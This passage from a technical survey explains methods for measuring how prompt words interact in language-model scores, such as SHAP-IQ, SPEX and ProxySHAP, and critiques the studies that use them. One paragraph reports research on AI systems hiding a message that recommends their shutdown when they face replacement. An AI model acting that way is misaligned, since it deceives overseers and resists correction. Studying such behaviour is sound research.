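Longer prompts require merging words into larger factors or keeping some words as a fixed background. In one example, Qin and colleagues ask the model to identify the bald or balding characters in a list of eight names from *The X-Files*. The request has 30 words, so treating each word as a factor would give about 1.07 billion subsets. They kept six function words, such as "from" and "who", as background and merged the other 24 words into 13 units, including "bald or balding" and each full name. This leaves 8,192 subsets, which would take a little over two hours at one second each.

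The results are exact for the 13 units, but each is a sum of word-level effects. With the background fixed, the dividend of "bald or balding" is the sum of seven word-level dividends: three for single words, three for pairs and one for the triple. The dividend of "bald or balding" with "Walter Skinner" is the sum of 21. No calculation on the 8,192 scores can separate these word-level effects.

Fixing words as background has a similar drawback, and the choice of words can be partly arbitrary. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* sets aside words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, and selects ten of the rest at random. A different ten could give different interactions for the same prompt.

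Qin and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they grouped words in this way. Those conclusions concern broad trends, such as larger models being less sensitive to formatting, so this result does not show that a particular interaction would remain under a different grouping.

An investigator can also keep the smaller factors and measure only how each pair interacts in the finished prompt. This requires scoring the full prompt, then scoring it with each factor removed in turn and with each pair removed in turn. For 20 factors, that means 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 scores rather than 1,048,576. The resulting discrete derivatives are exact when all the other factors are present, but they do not give the Shapley values or show how the pairs interact when other factors are missing. Larger combinations soon require many more scores, since 100 factors have 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples.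 Thies and colleagues point to this growth as a limit on regression models with a separate term for each interaction, and use decision trees to estimate interactions from a sample of subsets.

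## Estimating interactions when there are many factors

A prompt with 100 factors has about 10^30 subsets, and an investigator can usually measure the scores of only a few thousand. Those scores don't constrain the scores of the remaining subsets unless the investigator assumes something about how factors combine. Regression assumes that interactions involve only a few factors, SPEX assumes that only a few interactions have large effects, and tree-based methods assume that combinations of many factors contain smaller combinations with visible effects. SHAP-IQ makes none of these assumptions, but its estimates are noisier.

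An investigator can test most of these assumptions by fitting the model to some of the measured subsets and predicting the scores of the rest. R² on these held-out subsets can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than guessing the average score.

### Regression with single factors and pairs

If no interaction has more than two members, 100 factors need only 5,051 coefficients: one for the baseline, 100 for single factors and 4,950 for pairs. The investigator measures randomly chosen subsets and finds the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors. Fitting 5,051 coefficients takes at least 5,051 subsets, and more to check the result.

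*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) reduces this burden with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. The framework sorts prompt components into groups called strata and can include interaction terms for components in the same stratum. It uses ordinary regression for continuous scores and logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds, for yes-or-no scores. A zero coefficient does not prove that an interaction is absent, because the penalty also removes real effects that improve the fit too little to offset it. The framework also cannot detect an interaction that has no term in the model.

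In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) left interaction terms out of their main model. They studied what makes AI systems act in ways their users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the system down. They varied 12 features of the situation, including whether the AI faced replacement and whether the action would achieve its purpose. The study covered 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, with more than 600,000 runs.

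The features have up to eight possible values each, which gives about 7.4 million combinations, but each pairing of model and setting had about 2,400 runs on average. The main model has only 41 coefficients for the features, and including interactions between every pair would add another 734. Järviniemi and colleagues chose each feature's value independently of the others, which makes the separate effects easy to estimate. Because of this, someone could also fit interaction terms to the same data later.

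Without those terms, the model averages over any interaction. Suppose a threat of replacement quadruples the odds of unsanctioned behaviour when the action would work, and has no effect when the action would fail. The additive model would estimate that a threat roughly doubles the odds in both cases. This matters for the study's main question of how far the behaviour is strategic. The researchers found that strategic and non-strategic features had about equal predictive power. But a system that acts strategically should respond to a threat mainly when it can do something about it, so an additive model could understate the predictive power of the strategic features.

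### A pairwise model that misses a triple

Suppose a model needs documents A, B and C to answer a question. Its score rises by 8 when all three are present and does not change otherwise. The only non-zero dividend is therefore 8 for the triple. An investigator measures many random subsets, with each document present half the time, and fits a model with single and pair terms:

| Documents present | True gain | Prediction of the pairwise model | Error |
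|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Any one | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| All three | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The fitted coefficients are 1 for the baseline, −2 for each document and 4 for each pair. The 4 is a correct average, because the interaction between A and B is 0 without C and 8 with it. But it is wrong as a description of what A and B do on their own, and the −2 is wrong as a description of what a single document does on its own.

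The fit still looks good. The gains have a variance of 7 and the squared error is always 1, so R² is 6/7, or 0.86. More measurements won't raise R², because the model has no term for the triple, but adding that term brings it to 1.

A model with too many terms for the data, like the pairwise model in Liu's agent study, fits the subsets it was fitted to well but predicts others badly. A low R² on both the fitted and held-out subsets suggests missing terms, whereas a much lower R² on the held-out subsets suggests too little data. Noisy scores can also lower both R² values, so the investigator should measure some subsets more than once.

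### Averaging sampled scores

SHAP-IQ estimates an interaction index without fitting a model of the score. Any such index is a weighted sum of the scores of all 2^n subsets, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. As Thies and colleagues describe the method, it draws a subset, multiplies its score by its weight in the sum, and divides by the probability of drawing that subset. The average over many draws equals the index in expectation. The same sample can be used to estimate the index for every combination of factors, because each measured score contributes to every estimate.

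The drawback is that some important subsets rarely appear in the sample. Suppose there are 20 factors, and the investigator first draws the subset's size, with all sizes from 0 to 20 equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. For the Shapley interaction index, the subset that lacks only the members of the combination is especially important:

| Order of the interaction | Chance of drawing that subset | Multiplier on its score |
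|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 420 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,990 | 210 |
| 3 | 1 in 23,940 | 1,330 |

A sample of 1,000 subsets will probably not include the one that lacks only a given pair of factors. If that subset is included, a score of 1 on it moves the pair's estimate by 0.21. The corresponding subset for a triple is even less likely to be sampled, and the same score would move the triple's estimate by 1.33.

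Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate for an interaction of order k, where k is at least 2, grows no faster than V² × n^(k−1)/m, where V is the largest absolute score, n is the number of factors and m is the number of sampled subsets. For single factors, log n replaces n^(k−1). With 100 factors and 10,000 samples, and ignoring constant multipliers, the bound allows a standard error of up to 0.1V for a pair and V for a triple.

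The growth with n comes from using the same sample for every combination. If the investigator instead draws subsets in proportion to their weight for one chosen combination, the variance is at most 4^k × V²/m, whatever the number of factors. This method is practical for checking a few suspected interactions, but not for checking every triple among 100 factors.

KernelSHAP-IQ uses weighted regression instead of a plain average. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but impractical when there are many factors, because it needs enough subsets to fit all the higher-order terms and its running time grows with the square of n.

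SHAP-IQ doesn't assume that any interactions are absent, so its estimates typically fail by being noisy. An investigator can detect the noise by splitting the sampled subsets into two halves and comparing the estimates from each. Held-out prediction is a less suitable test, because Shapley values are designed to divide the full gain, not to predict the scores of partial inputs. In the *SPEX* experiments, Shapley values had an R² of −17.31 on film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, while another method that also gave each word one number reached 0.59. The negative R² alone doesn't show that the Shapley values were badly estimated.

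### SPEX and the search for a few large effects

SPEX looks for the largest coefficients in the Fourier expansion, whose terms are products of +1 for each present factor and −1 for each absent one. It chooses which subsets of factors to score so that it can identify the combinations that matter from the scores, including combinations larger than pairs or triples.

For example, two switches can control three factors, A, B and C. Switch 1 controls A, switch 2 controls B, and both control C. A factor is absent when an odd number of its switches are on, so the four settings leave all three factors, only B, only A, or only C present. If presence is coded as +1 and absence as −1, A equals the product of B and C in all four subsets. The scores therefore determine only the sum of the coefficients for A and the pair BC.

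To separate them, the investigator reverses B in all four subsets, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent. This gives AC, the empty set, AB and BC. The contribution of A stays the same, but the contribution of BC changes sign. If the measured sum changes sign too, the large coefficient belongs to BC.

SPEX normally uses eight switches, which have 256 settings, and assigns each factor a random set of switches. The scores give 256 sums, or bins, and each of the 2^n coefficients falls into one of them. If 100 coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, each large coefficient has a 68 per cent chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX repeats the process with three independent assignments, so about 97 per cent of the large coefficients should be the only large one in their bin at least once.

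SPEX identifies the factors in each combination by reversing groups of factors. A coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of factors from the reversed group. Reversing one factor at a time would also identify each combination's members, but 1,000 factors would need 1,000 extra rounds of 256 subsets.

The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. These codes add check digits to a message so that a receiver can find and correct a limited number of wrong digits. In SPEX, the message has a 1 for each factor in the combination and a 0 for every other factor, and the sign changes supply the check digits. The decoder starts with a message of all zeros and treats each factor in the combination as a wrong digit to correct.

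With the usual settings, the basic decoder can repair five digits. Each factor in a combination takes one repair, as does each sign that SPEX misreads because of smaller effects in the same bin. The decoder can therefore tolerate three wrong signs for a pair, but none for a combination of five. SPEX also has a refined decoder that retries the least certain signs and can sometimes exceed this limit.

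After identifying a combination, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the bin that contains it in each of the three assignments. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a bin, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds no new combinations.

For 974 to 1,992 factors, SPEX needs 55 groups. With the original subsets, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, or about 12 hours at one second each. For 93 to 215 factors, it takes 31,488 calls. Because the program chooses every subset in advance, the calls can run at the same time. For 11 factors, the same settings would require 16,128 calls, but only 2,048 subsets exist, so evaluating every subset takes fewer calls.

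*SPEX* reports R² on 10,000 random subsets per input. The tasks were rating film reviews, answering HotpotQA questions, and answering questions from DROP, a benchmark that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage:

| Task and number of factors | SPEX | Single factors and pairs | Best result with single factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
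| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | – | 0.44 |

SPEX always predicts better than a model with only single factors, but on long inputs the advantage is often modest. Where pairwise regression is practical, it predicts nearly as well as SPEX, except on HotpotQA, where it falls further behind on the shortest inputs and does slightly better on inputs with 32 to 63 sentences. SPEX is most useful when there are too many pairs to list. Even then, it leaves 29 per cent of the variation in the model's scores unexplained on the longest reviews.

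If many coefficients are large, they share bins and the decoder can no longer separate them. With 2,000 large coefficients, the chance that a given one is alone in its bin is 0.04 per cent. Many coefficients can be large even if the Harsanyi dividends are extremely sparse, because a single dividend of order ten spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients, most of which involve at least five factors. The problem shows up as a low R² on held-out subsets, provided the missing effect is common enough to influence the scores.

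Converting the results back to dividends can also magnify errors, because the formula for a dividend of order k multiplies Fourier coefficients by 2^k. In the three-document case, the pairwise model omits a single Fourier coefficient of 1 and therefore loses the whole triple dividend of 8.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model calls by assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that smaller combinations of the same factors also have large coefficients. They tested this assumption on film reviews and on images with captions. For each combination with one of the largest Fourier coefficients, they removed one factor at a time and checked whether the smaller combination's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true of more than 80 per cent of the smaller combinations.

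Smaller combinations can have nonzero Fourier coefficients without having effects of their own. For example, the gain from the three documents has eight Fourier coefficients of 1, so it is perfectly hierarchical, but A, B, C and their pairs all have dividends of zero. The hierarchy helps because a decision tree can find the larger combinations through the smaller ones.

A decision tree predicts a score by repeatedly splitting subsets according to whether a factor is present. In random subsets, the average gain is 2 with A and 0 without it. Among subsets with A, the average is 4 with B and 0 without it. Among subsets with both A and B, the gain is 8 with C and 0 without it. Each split leading to the triple of A, B and C therefore improves the prediction.

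ProxySPEX measures random subsets, then uses gradient boosting to fit a long sequence of trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It extracts the Fourier coefficients by working up each tree from the final predictions. At the question about C, the predictions are 8 and 0. Half their sum gives a constant of 4, and half their difference gives a coefficient of 4 for C. Repeating the calculation at B gives four coefficients of 2, and repeating it at A gives eight coefficients of 1. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to predict nearly as well as the full set. ProxySPEX can then refit those coefficients to the measured scores if that improves prediction on held-out data.

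For n factors, Butler and colleagues fit the trees using between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) subsets, or about 1,300 to 5,300 subsets for 100 factors. They tested the predictions on another 1,000 subsets per input, and report that ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. As they added data, regression with only single factors stopped improving, as expected when a model has missing terms, while ProxySPEX continued to improve.

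Trees have trouble finding an interaction when no smaller group of its factors affects the average score. Suppose a score is 1 when an odd number of five factors is present and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether any four of the factors are present still leaves the average at one half, so a tree has no basis for choosing a useful first split. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly on synthetic scores made from ten random effects of this kind. Testing on held-out subsets reveals the failure, because the trees may fit chance patterns in the measured scores but cannot predict new ones. SPEX is worth trying when such effects are suspected, since ten large coefficients are very sparse even if they are not hierarchical.

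### ProxySHAP and the remaining error

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees but calculates interaction indices directly from them. Each final prediction in a tree applies only when certain factors are present and others are absent. For example, a prediction of 6 for subsets with A but without B contributes 6 to the dividend of A and −6 to the dividend of the pair A and B. ProxySHAP adds up these contributions using the weights of the chosen index.

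Only factors that appear together on one path through a tree can interact, so most combinations receive zero without a separate calculation. Extracting all the Fourier coefficients can take time that grows as 4^d for a tree of depth d, whereas ProxySHAP computes one interaction in time proportional to the size of the tree.

These indices are exact for the trees, but the trees' predictions may differ from the language model's scores. ProxySHAP can correct for the difference. Because the indices are linear, the index of the model's score equals the index of the trees' prediction plus the index of the remaining error. ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second with SHAP-IQ's method.

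The pairwise model of the three documents shows why this helps. Its predictions give each document a Shapley value of −2 + ½(4 + 4) = 2, while the correct value is 8/3. Its errors give each document a Shapley value of 2/3, which is the missing amount. The errors are also never larger than 1, compared with 8 for the original gains, so the variance bound is 64 times lower. However, the triple's dividend of 8 lies entirely in these errors, and SHAP-IQ is least precise for high-order interactions.

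Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. They usually measured the squared error relative to the size of the true interactions, averaged over 30 inputs per dataset. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many model calls, often by several orders of magnitude. Previously, ProxySPEX had been the best method with few calls and KernelSHAP-IQ with many.

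Boosted trees had an advantage on some of the tabular datasets because the model being explained was also made of boosted trees. ProxySHAP also performed well on other kinds of model, so this advantage does not explain the whole result. For text, the true values came from exact enumeration, which was used only up to 25 factors, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about prompts with hundreds of words.

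On 32 of the datasets, all of them tabular, the correction reduced errors for pairs as the number of calls increased, but it helped less with more factors. For higher-order interactions, it could make the estimates worse even with many calls. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 factors. With more factors, the number of samples should be much larger than n^(k−1), and in their experiments this worked only for medium-sized problems with more than 10,000 calls. In a separate test on image-text pairs with about 60 to 72 factors, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanation.

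ProxySHAP uses the same subsets to fit the trees and to estimate the remaining error. The researchers found that this worked better than splitting the sample, although their variance theorem then no longer strictly applies. Reusing the subsets can also hide overfitting that held-out subsets would expose. If the trees fit every measured subset perfectly, the remaining errors are all zero and the correction changes nothing, however poor the predictions are on other subsets.

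### Which subsets to hold out

Random subsets are a weak test of what happens near the full prompt. If each of 1,000 words is kept with probability one half, about 95 per cent of the subsets contain between 469 and 531 words. A model can predict the scores of such subsets well and still be wrong about the complete text.

High-order effects are especially easy to miss. Suppose ten factors each add 1 to the score, and having all ten together adds another 5. The full score is 15, but a model without the joint effect predicts 10. Only one random subset in 1,024 contains all ten factors, so the model's R² is above 0.99 despite this error.

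The remedy is to hold out some subsets that lack only a few factors. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* both include a similar test. They use the fitted model to choose the factors whose joint removal should change the score most, then remove them and measure the actual change. ProxySPEX found factors with more influence than those found by regression on single factors. With the same number of calls, SPEX did better than that regression only on the film reviews, because it had too few subsets for the other tasks.

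## What interaction studies of language models have found

SPEX and the tree-based methods work well only when a few effects account for most of the score. Researchers have tested this condition on prompts short enough to measure every subset, and have used the resulting interactions to compare prompts, models and instructions. Many also make the stronger claim that the large interactions are patterns the model uses to choose its words.

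### How few interactions are enough

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, tested OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, small by current standards. They had the model write sentences on subjects such as physics and medicine, replaced different words with a padding token, and recorded the log-odds of the next word. Each sentence had only a few large dividends, and the strongest 50 to 200 nearly reproduced the scores of all the masked versions. However, the researchers measured the spread of the errors within groups of 50 neighbouring scores, which would miss an error shared by the whole group.

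In most of their examples, a single word has the largest effect. For a sentence about Newton's laws that the model continued with "line", the word "straight" has an effect of 9.65. The next largest effect, for "laws" and "straight" together, is 0.62. If ten words acted independently, only ten of their 1,023 dividends would differ from zero, so sparsity is weak evidence of interaction.

Ren, Gao and colleagues proved that interactions must be sparse if three conditions hold. First, no interaction involves more than M factors. Second, the average gain never falls as more factors are present. Third, the average gain with m′ factors is at least (m′/m)^p times the average gain with a larger number, m. With p = 1.5, half of the factors must on average produce at least 35 per cent of the full gain. Factors that act independently give p = 1, and the researchers measured p at about 0.9 to 1.5 in language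 models.

The proof uses the average gain at each subset size. A combination of k factors lies inside a random subset of m of the n factors with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so these averages determine the sum of the dividends at each order. The conditions limit these sums. A small sum then limits the number of large dividends, unless positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose the pair dividends sum to 5, and a dividend is large if its absolute value is at least 0.1. If half of the total absolute value remains after cancellation, that total is 10, and at most 100 pairs can be large. If only 1 per cent remains, the total is 500 and the limit rises to 5,000.

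Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the result on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using ten words from each sentence as factors. They counted an interaction as large if it reached 5 per cent of the strongest one:

| Model | Sentences that meet the second condition | Large interactions in those sentences | Large interactions in the other sentences | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
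| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The counts are averages, out of a possible 1,024 subsets. Sentences that violated the second condition had more large interactions, but still few, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for sparsity. The first condition restricts little here because the researchers set M to 9, which rules out only the interaction among all ten words.

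The 5 per cent threshold also depends on the strongest effect, so one dominant word can make all other effects look negligible. In the sentence with "straight", the threshold would be 0.48, so a hundred interactions of 0.4 would each fall below it, although they would add up to 40.

Ren, Gao and colleagues themselves list some cases in which sparsity fails. Random noise makes most dividends non-zero, as does a score that depends on whether the number of factors present is odd or even. Redundancy, which is common in text, is another case. If any one of ten sentences is enough to answer a question, all 1,023 dividends are equally large.

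### Splitting the score into AND and OR effects

Harsanyi dividends are AND effects. To handle redundancy, Li and Zhang add OR effects, which count when at least one member of a set is present. In their example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion.

OR effects are dividends calculated by starting with the full input and removing factors. For a single factor, the OR effect is the drop in the score when that factor alone is removed. For a pair, it is v(A) + v(B) − v(AB) − v(∅). The redundant pair, with gains of 0, 4, 4 and 4, has three nonzero AND effects (4, 4 and −4) but only one nonzero OR effect, which is 4 for the pair. The complementary pair, with gains of 0, 0, 0 and 4, has one nonzero AND effect and three nonzero OR effects.

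AND effects alone can reproduce every score, and so can OR effects alone. To combine them, Li and Zhang divide each score into an AND part, v(S)/2 + p(S), and an OR part, v(S)/2 − p(S), where p(S) can be any number. An optimiser then chooses p(S) for every subset to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. Li and Zhang also suggest allowing each reconstructed score to be off by up to 5 per cent of the total gain, which removes more of the small effects.

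This split is not unique. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the score, whatever else is present. Two explanations fit all four gains:

| Effects | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A, 2 for B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 for "A and B", 2 for "A or B" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation can have a smaller sum, because every effect is active on the full input, where the effects must add up to 4. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer two independent words over two interactions. More generally, all explanations that account for the full gain with only positive effects have the same sum. The usual starting point, p(S) = 0, gives the first explanation here, but with real scores the starting point is rarely a minimum.

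The fitting itself also creates some sparsity. Because there are twice as many possible effects as scores, there is always a minimum in which at least half of the effects are exactly zero, even if the scores are random.

Qin and colleagues tested sparsity in 2026 using AND-OR effects. On multiple-choice questions like the one about animals that do not lay eggs, the strongest 3 or 5 per cent of the effects nearly reproduced the scores of all the masked prompts. A question with 13 words has 16,384 possible effects, so 3 or 5 per cent is about 490 or 820 effects. That is far fewer than the 8,192 scores, but a model with only single words and pairs would need 92 coefficients, and it would be useful to compare its fit. The effects are also calculated from the same scores that they reproduce. The test of SPEX was harder because it required predicting scores for subsets that had not been used to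 fit the model.

### What a change of formatting does

Qin and colleagues then asked how much interactions change when only the template around a question changes. They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their five templates differ in capital letters, colons and option markers, such as "A." or "A)".

For each pair of templates, they scale the effects so that the strongest is 1, then keep every interaction whose effect exceeds 0.1 in size under at least one template. If an interaction has effects I₁ and I₂ under the two templates, it contributes:

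|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|)/2]

The model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average over interactions, template pairs and questions. An unchanged effect contributes 0, and an effect that disappears or changes sign contributes the maximum of 2, even if its new value is tiny. In the question about eggs, without the scaling, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" would contribute 0.03, and the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" would contribute 2.

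The models' scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, because an effect that keeps its sign has to grow about 4.5-fold to contribute that much.

When a new template changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Half would also reverse by chance if positive and negative effects were equally common and the interactions under the two templates were unrelated. When the answer stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still changed sign or more than doubled or halved in size (60 to 80 per cent in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues plot).

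They conclude that comparing answers misses instability inside the model. The fitting could explain part of this instability, because when several AND-OR explanations tie or nearly tie, a slight change in the scores can move the optimiser from one to another. Repeating the extraction for a single template, with different starting points or a little added noise, would show how much change the fitting produces by itself.

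Models with a lower IPS tended to answer more consistently across templates, so IPS measures something that affects the output. The ranking of the models hardly depends on the choice of 0.1 as the threshold. Across 16 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20, the average rank correlation was 0.99.

Four factors were associated with a lower IPS. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were almost always less sensitive than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. This difference remained when the number of active parameters was similar. Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered IPS, and for most models the first example had the largest effect.

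Some of these comparisons change more than one thing at once. The prompts with solved examples also contain an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the basic templates lack, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also used different mask tokens for different models. Within the Qwen3 series, for example, they used one token for the 4B and 32B models and another for the 8B and 14B models, so the comparison by size also changes the baseline. Base and fine-tuned versions of a model usually had the same mask token, which makes that comparison more reliable.

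All four factors mainly stabilised low-order interactions, which involve at most a third of the words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words remained highly sensitive. Qin and colleagues find this unexpected because low-order interactions were already the most stable. It is less surprising if high-order effects are mostly magnified noise, because improvements would then be visible only at low orders.

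The same trends appeared in open-ended tasks and when the researchers paraphrased prompts or reordered instructions. The trends are therefore unlikely to depend on a few quirks of the templates, but they could still depend on the decomposition, which was the same throughout.

### Do different models have the same interactions?

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares interactions across models instead of across templates. The study covers 16 open models and uses 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the researchers explain the score of the same next token. They call an interaction shared if it is large and has the same sign in both models, even if its exact size differs.

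On average, a pair of models shared 2 to 22 interactions per token, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score, while the others largely cancelled one another out.

To measure agreement, the researchers added up the shared effects and the other effects separately, then divided the size of the shared total by the combined size of the two totals. For pairs of relatively strong models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, agreement was between 61 and 77 per cent, even across model families. Older models, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B, agreed less with the others.

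The measure uses net totals, so it rises when effects that are not shared cancel each other. Suppose the shared effects add 3 to the score, and the others add 5 and subtract 4. The totals are 3 and 1, so the measure is 75 per cent, although the shared effects make up only a quarter of the combined strength of 12. The study treats the cancelling effects as noise-like, which would justify ignoring them. But then most of the large interactions the method extracted are noise, and a large interaction is not necessarily a pattern of inference.

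The choice of target token also favours agreement. For each pair of models, the researchers picked the token with the best combined rank, which both models usually ranked highly, so the figures describe cases in which the models already agree about the output. This cannot fully explain the agreement, since the older models scored lower under the same rule. Still, two models trained on similar text could learn the same phrases and respond similarly to masking while combining the words differently internally.

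### Grammar, idioms and instructions

In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) compared Shapley-Taylor values for pairs of inputs with known features of language, which provides evidence from outside the decomposition. In autoregressive text models, the values correlated with syntactic proximity, which is how close two words are in the grammatical structure of a sentence. For example, "keys" and "are" are syntactically close in "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", even though four words separate them.

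Both autoregressive models and models trained to fill in masked words showed interactions within idioms. In speech models, interactions were stronger where a neighbouring consonant is likely to affect the sound of a vowel or an approximant (such as "w" or "y").

These results are stronger evidence than sparsity because the Shapley-Taylor formula does not refer to grammar or pronunciation. Words that are close in grammar are usually also close in the text, so the correlation with syntax is most convincing if it holds among pairs that are equally far apart in the text. Pair values at order two also include shares of larger combinations, so part of the value for two words in an idiom may belong to a longer phrase.

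Whole instructions can be factors too. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a teacher model to train a student model on prompts that contain several constraints, such as a length limit and a required tone. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in the response, first with all the constraints in the prompt and then with each one left out in turn. The resulting drops in log-probability are summed over the constraints to give the token an extra reward.

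Their Möbius analysis shows that this sum weights each dividend by its order, as the removal test always does. Two constraints that overlap completely, such as "no more than 50 words" and "at most 50 words", could add nothing to the reward, because leaving one out still gives the teacher the other. Zheng, Yu and colleagues considered adding each constraint alone instead, but that would ignore every interaction.

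With the extra reward, a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 51.4 per cent on seven instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 47.6 per cent without it. The sum is therefore a useful training signal, but it does not show which constraints interact. For a prompt with five constraints, scoring the same response under all 32 subsets of those constraints would show this.

### Patterns in the model or a summary of its behaviour?

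Shen and colleagues call large interactions "symbolic concepts", and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* calls them "primitive inference patterns". On this view, the model detects a combination such as "green hand" and adds its effect to the score. A more cautious view is that interactions compactly summarize how the score responds to masking, and that the model may calculate the score differently.

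The argument for the stronger view is that interactions are sparse and recur across inputs and models. Arbitrary scores would not produce a short list of dividends, and a summary that fitted only one prompt would not be expected to reappear elsewhere. Shen and colleagues tested recurrence with pairs of similar sentences that lead to the same next word, such as two sentences about diabetes and the body's ability to use glucose. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.57 for the five strongest interactions in each sentence and 0.42 for the strongest 30.

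These figures need a baseline because they cover only interactions among words that both sentences contain, and masking should have similar effects on similar sentences however the model works. Pairs of sentences that share many words but lead to different next words would show how much of the similarity comes from wording alone.

Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that recurrence follows from sparsity, because a network would otherwise need an enormous number of patterns. But their theorem limits the number of large interactions for each input, not across all inputs, so it does not rule out that many patterns overall. They also attribute sparsity to the task rather than to the network's architecture. Their proof uses only the scores, so it would also apply to a lookup table that returned the same scores without detecting any phrases. The theorem therefore supports the view that interactions are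 a compact summary of the scores, but it cannot establish that the network detects the corresponding phrases.

The interactions also depend on choices outside the model. A different mask or scale can create or remove an interaction, and the AND-OR fitting can describe the same scores in more than one way. The formatting results are a further difficulty, since the effect of a basic inference pattern should not reverse because a heading is in capitals.

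The findings are easier to reconcile if only a small set of interactions is robust. Low-order interactions were the most stable across templates, and the few interactions that different models shared were mostly low-order. There is much weaker evidence that the dozens of others that pass the usual thresholds are patterns in the model.

Most of the evidence for the stronger view also comes from connected researchers. Quanshi Zhang co-wrote the comparison between models and the studies by Shen and colleagues, by Ren, Gao and colleagues, and by Li and Zhang. Wen Shen, first author of the 2023 study, is corresponding author of the work on formatting. The studies are therefore not independent replications, though this does not make their results wrong.

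An example from Shen and colleagues shows that a summary of the strongest effects can omit a cause of the model's answer. Given a prompt in which Mike's mum had three kids, two of them called Luis and Drake, OPT-1.3B gave the third kid's name as "Drake". The word "Drake" had by far the strongest effect on this answer, at 6.94. But the researchers found that without the line break at the start of the prompt, the model answered "Mike". None of the five strongest effects they list includes the line break.

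Predicting the scores of new masked prompts cannot settle the dispute, because both views imply that these predictions will be good. A better test changes something other than the masks. If "green hand" contributes the meaning "beginner", the interaction should also appear when the target word is "novice" and when the phrase occurs in an unrelated sentence. The investigator should predict the size of the effect in the new sentence before measuring it. If the interaction only summarizes one set of masked prompts, there is no reason to expect this prediction to succeed.

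It would be more direct to intervene inside the model, leaving both words visible but blocking the attention that carries information from "green" to "hand". If the model combines the words there, their joint effect should disappear, while their separate effects and unrelated interactions remain. The model may instead combine them at a later position, so the investigator would need to try several routes. If no internal change removes the joint effect without disturbing much else, the interaction is probably not a separate unit in the model's calculation.

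Researchers could first try this test on small networks whose calculations they know. For example, one network could return the larger of two inputs and another could compute x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Masking cannot distinguish these two networks when each input is 0 or 1. An internal test that also failed to distinguish them would be of little use on a language model.

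## How integrated gradients over tokens differ

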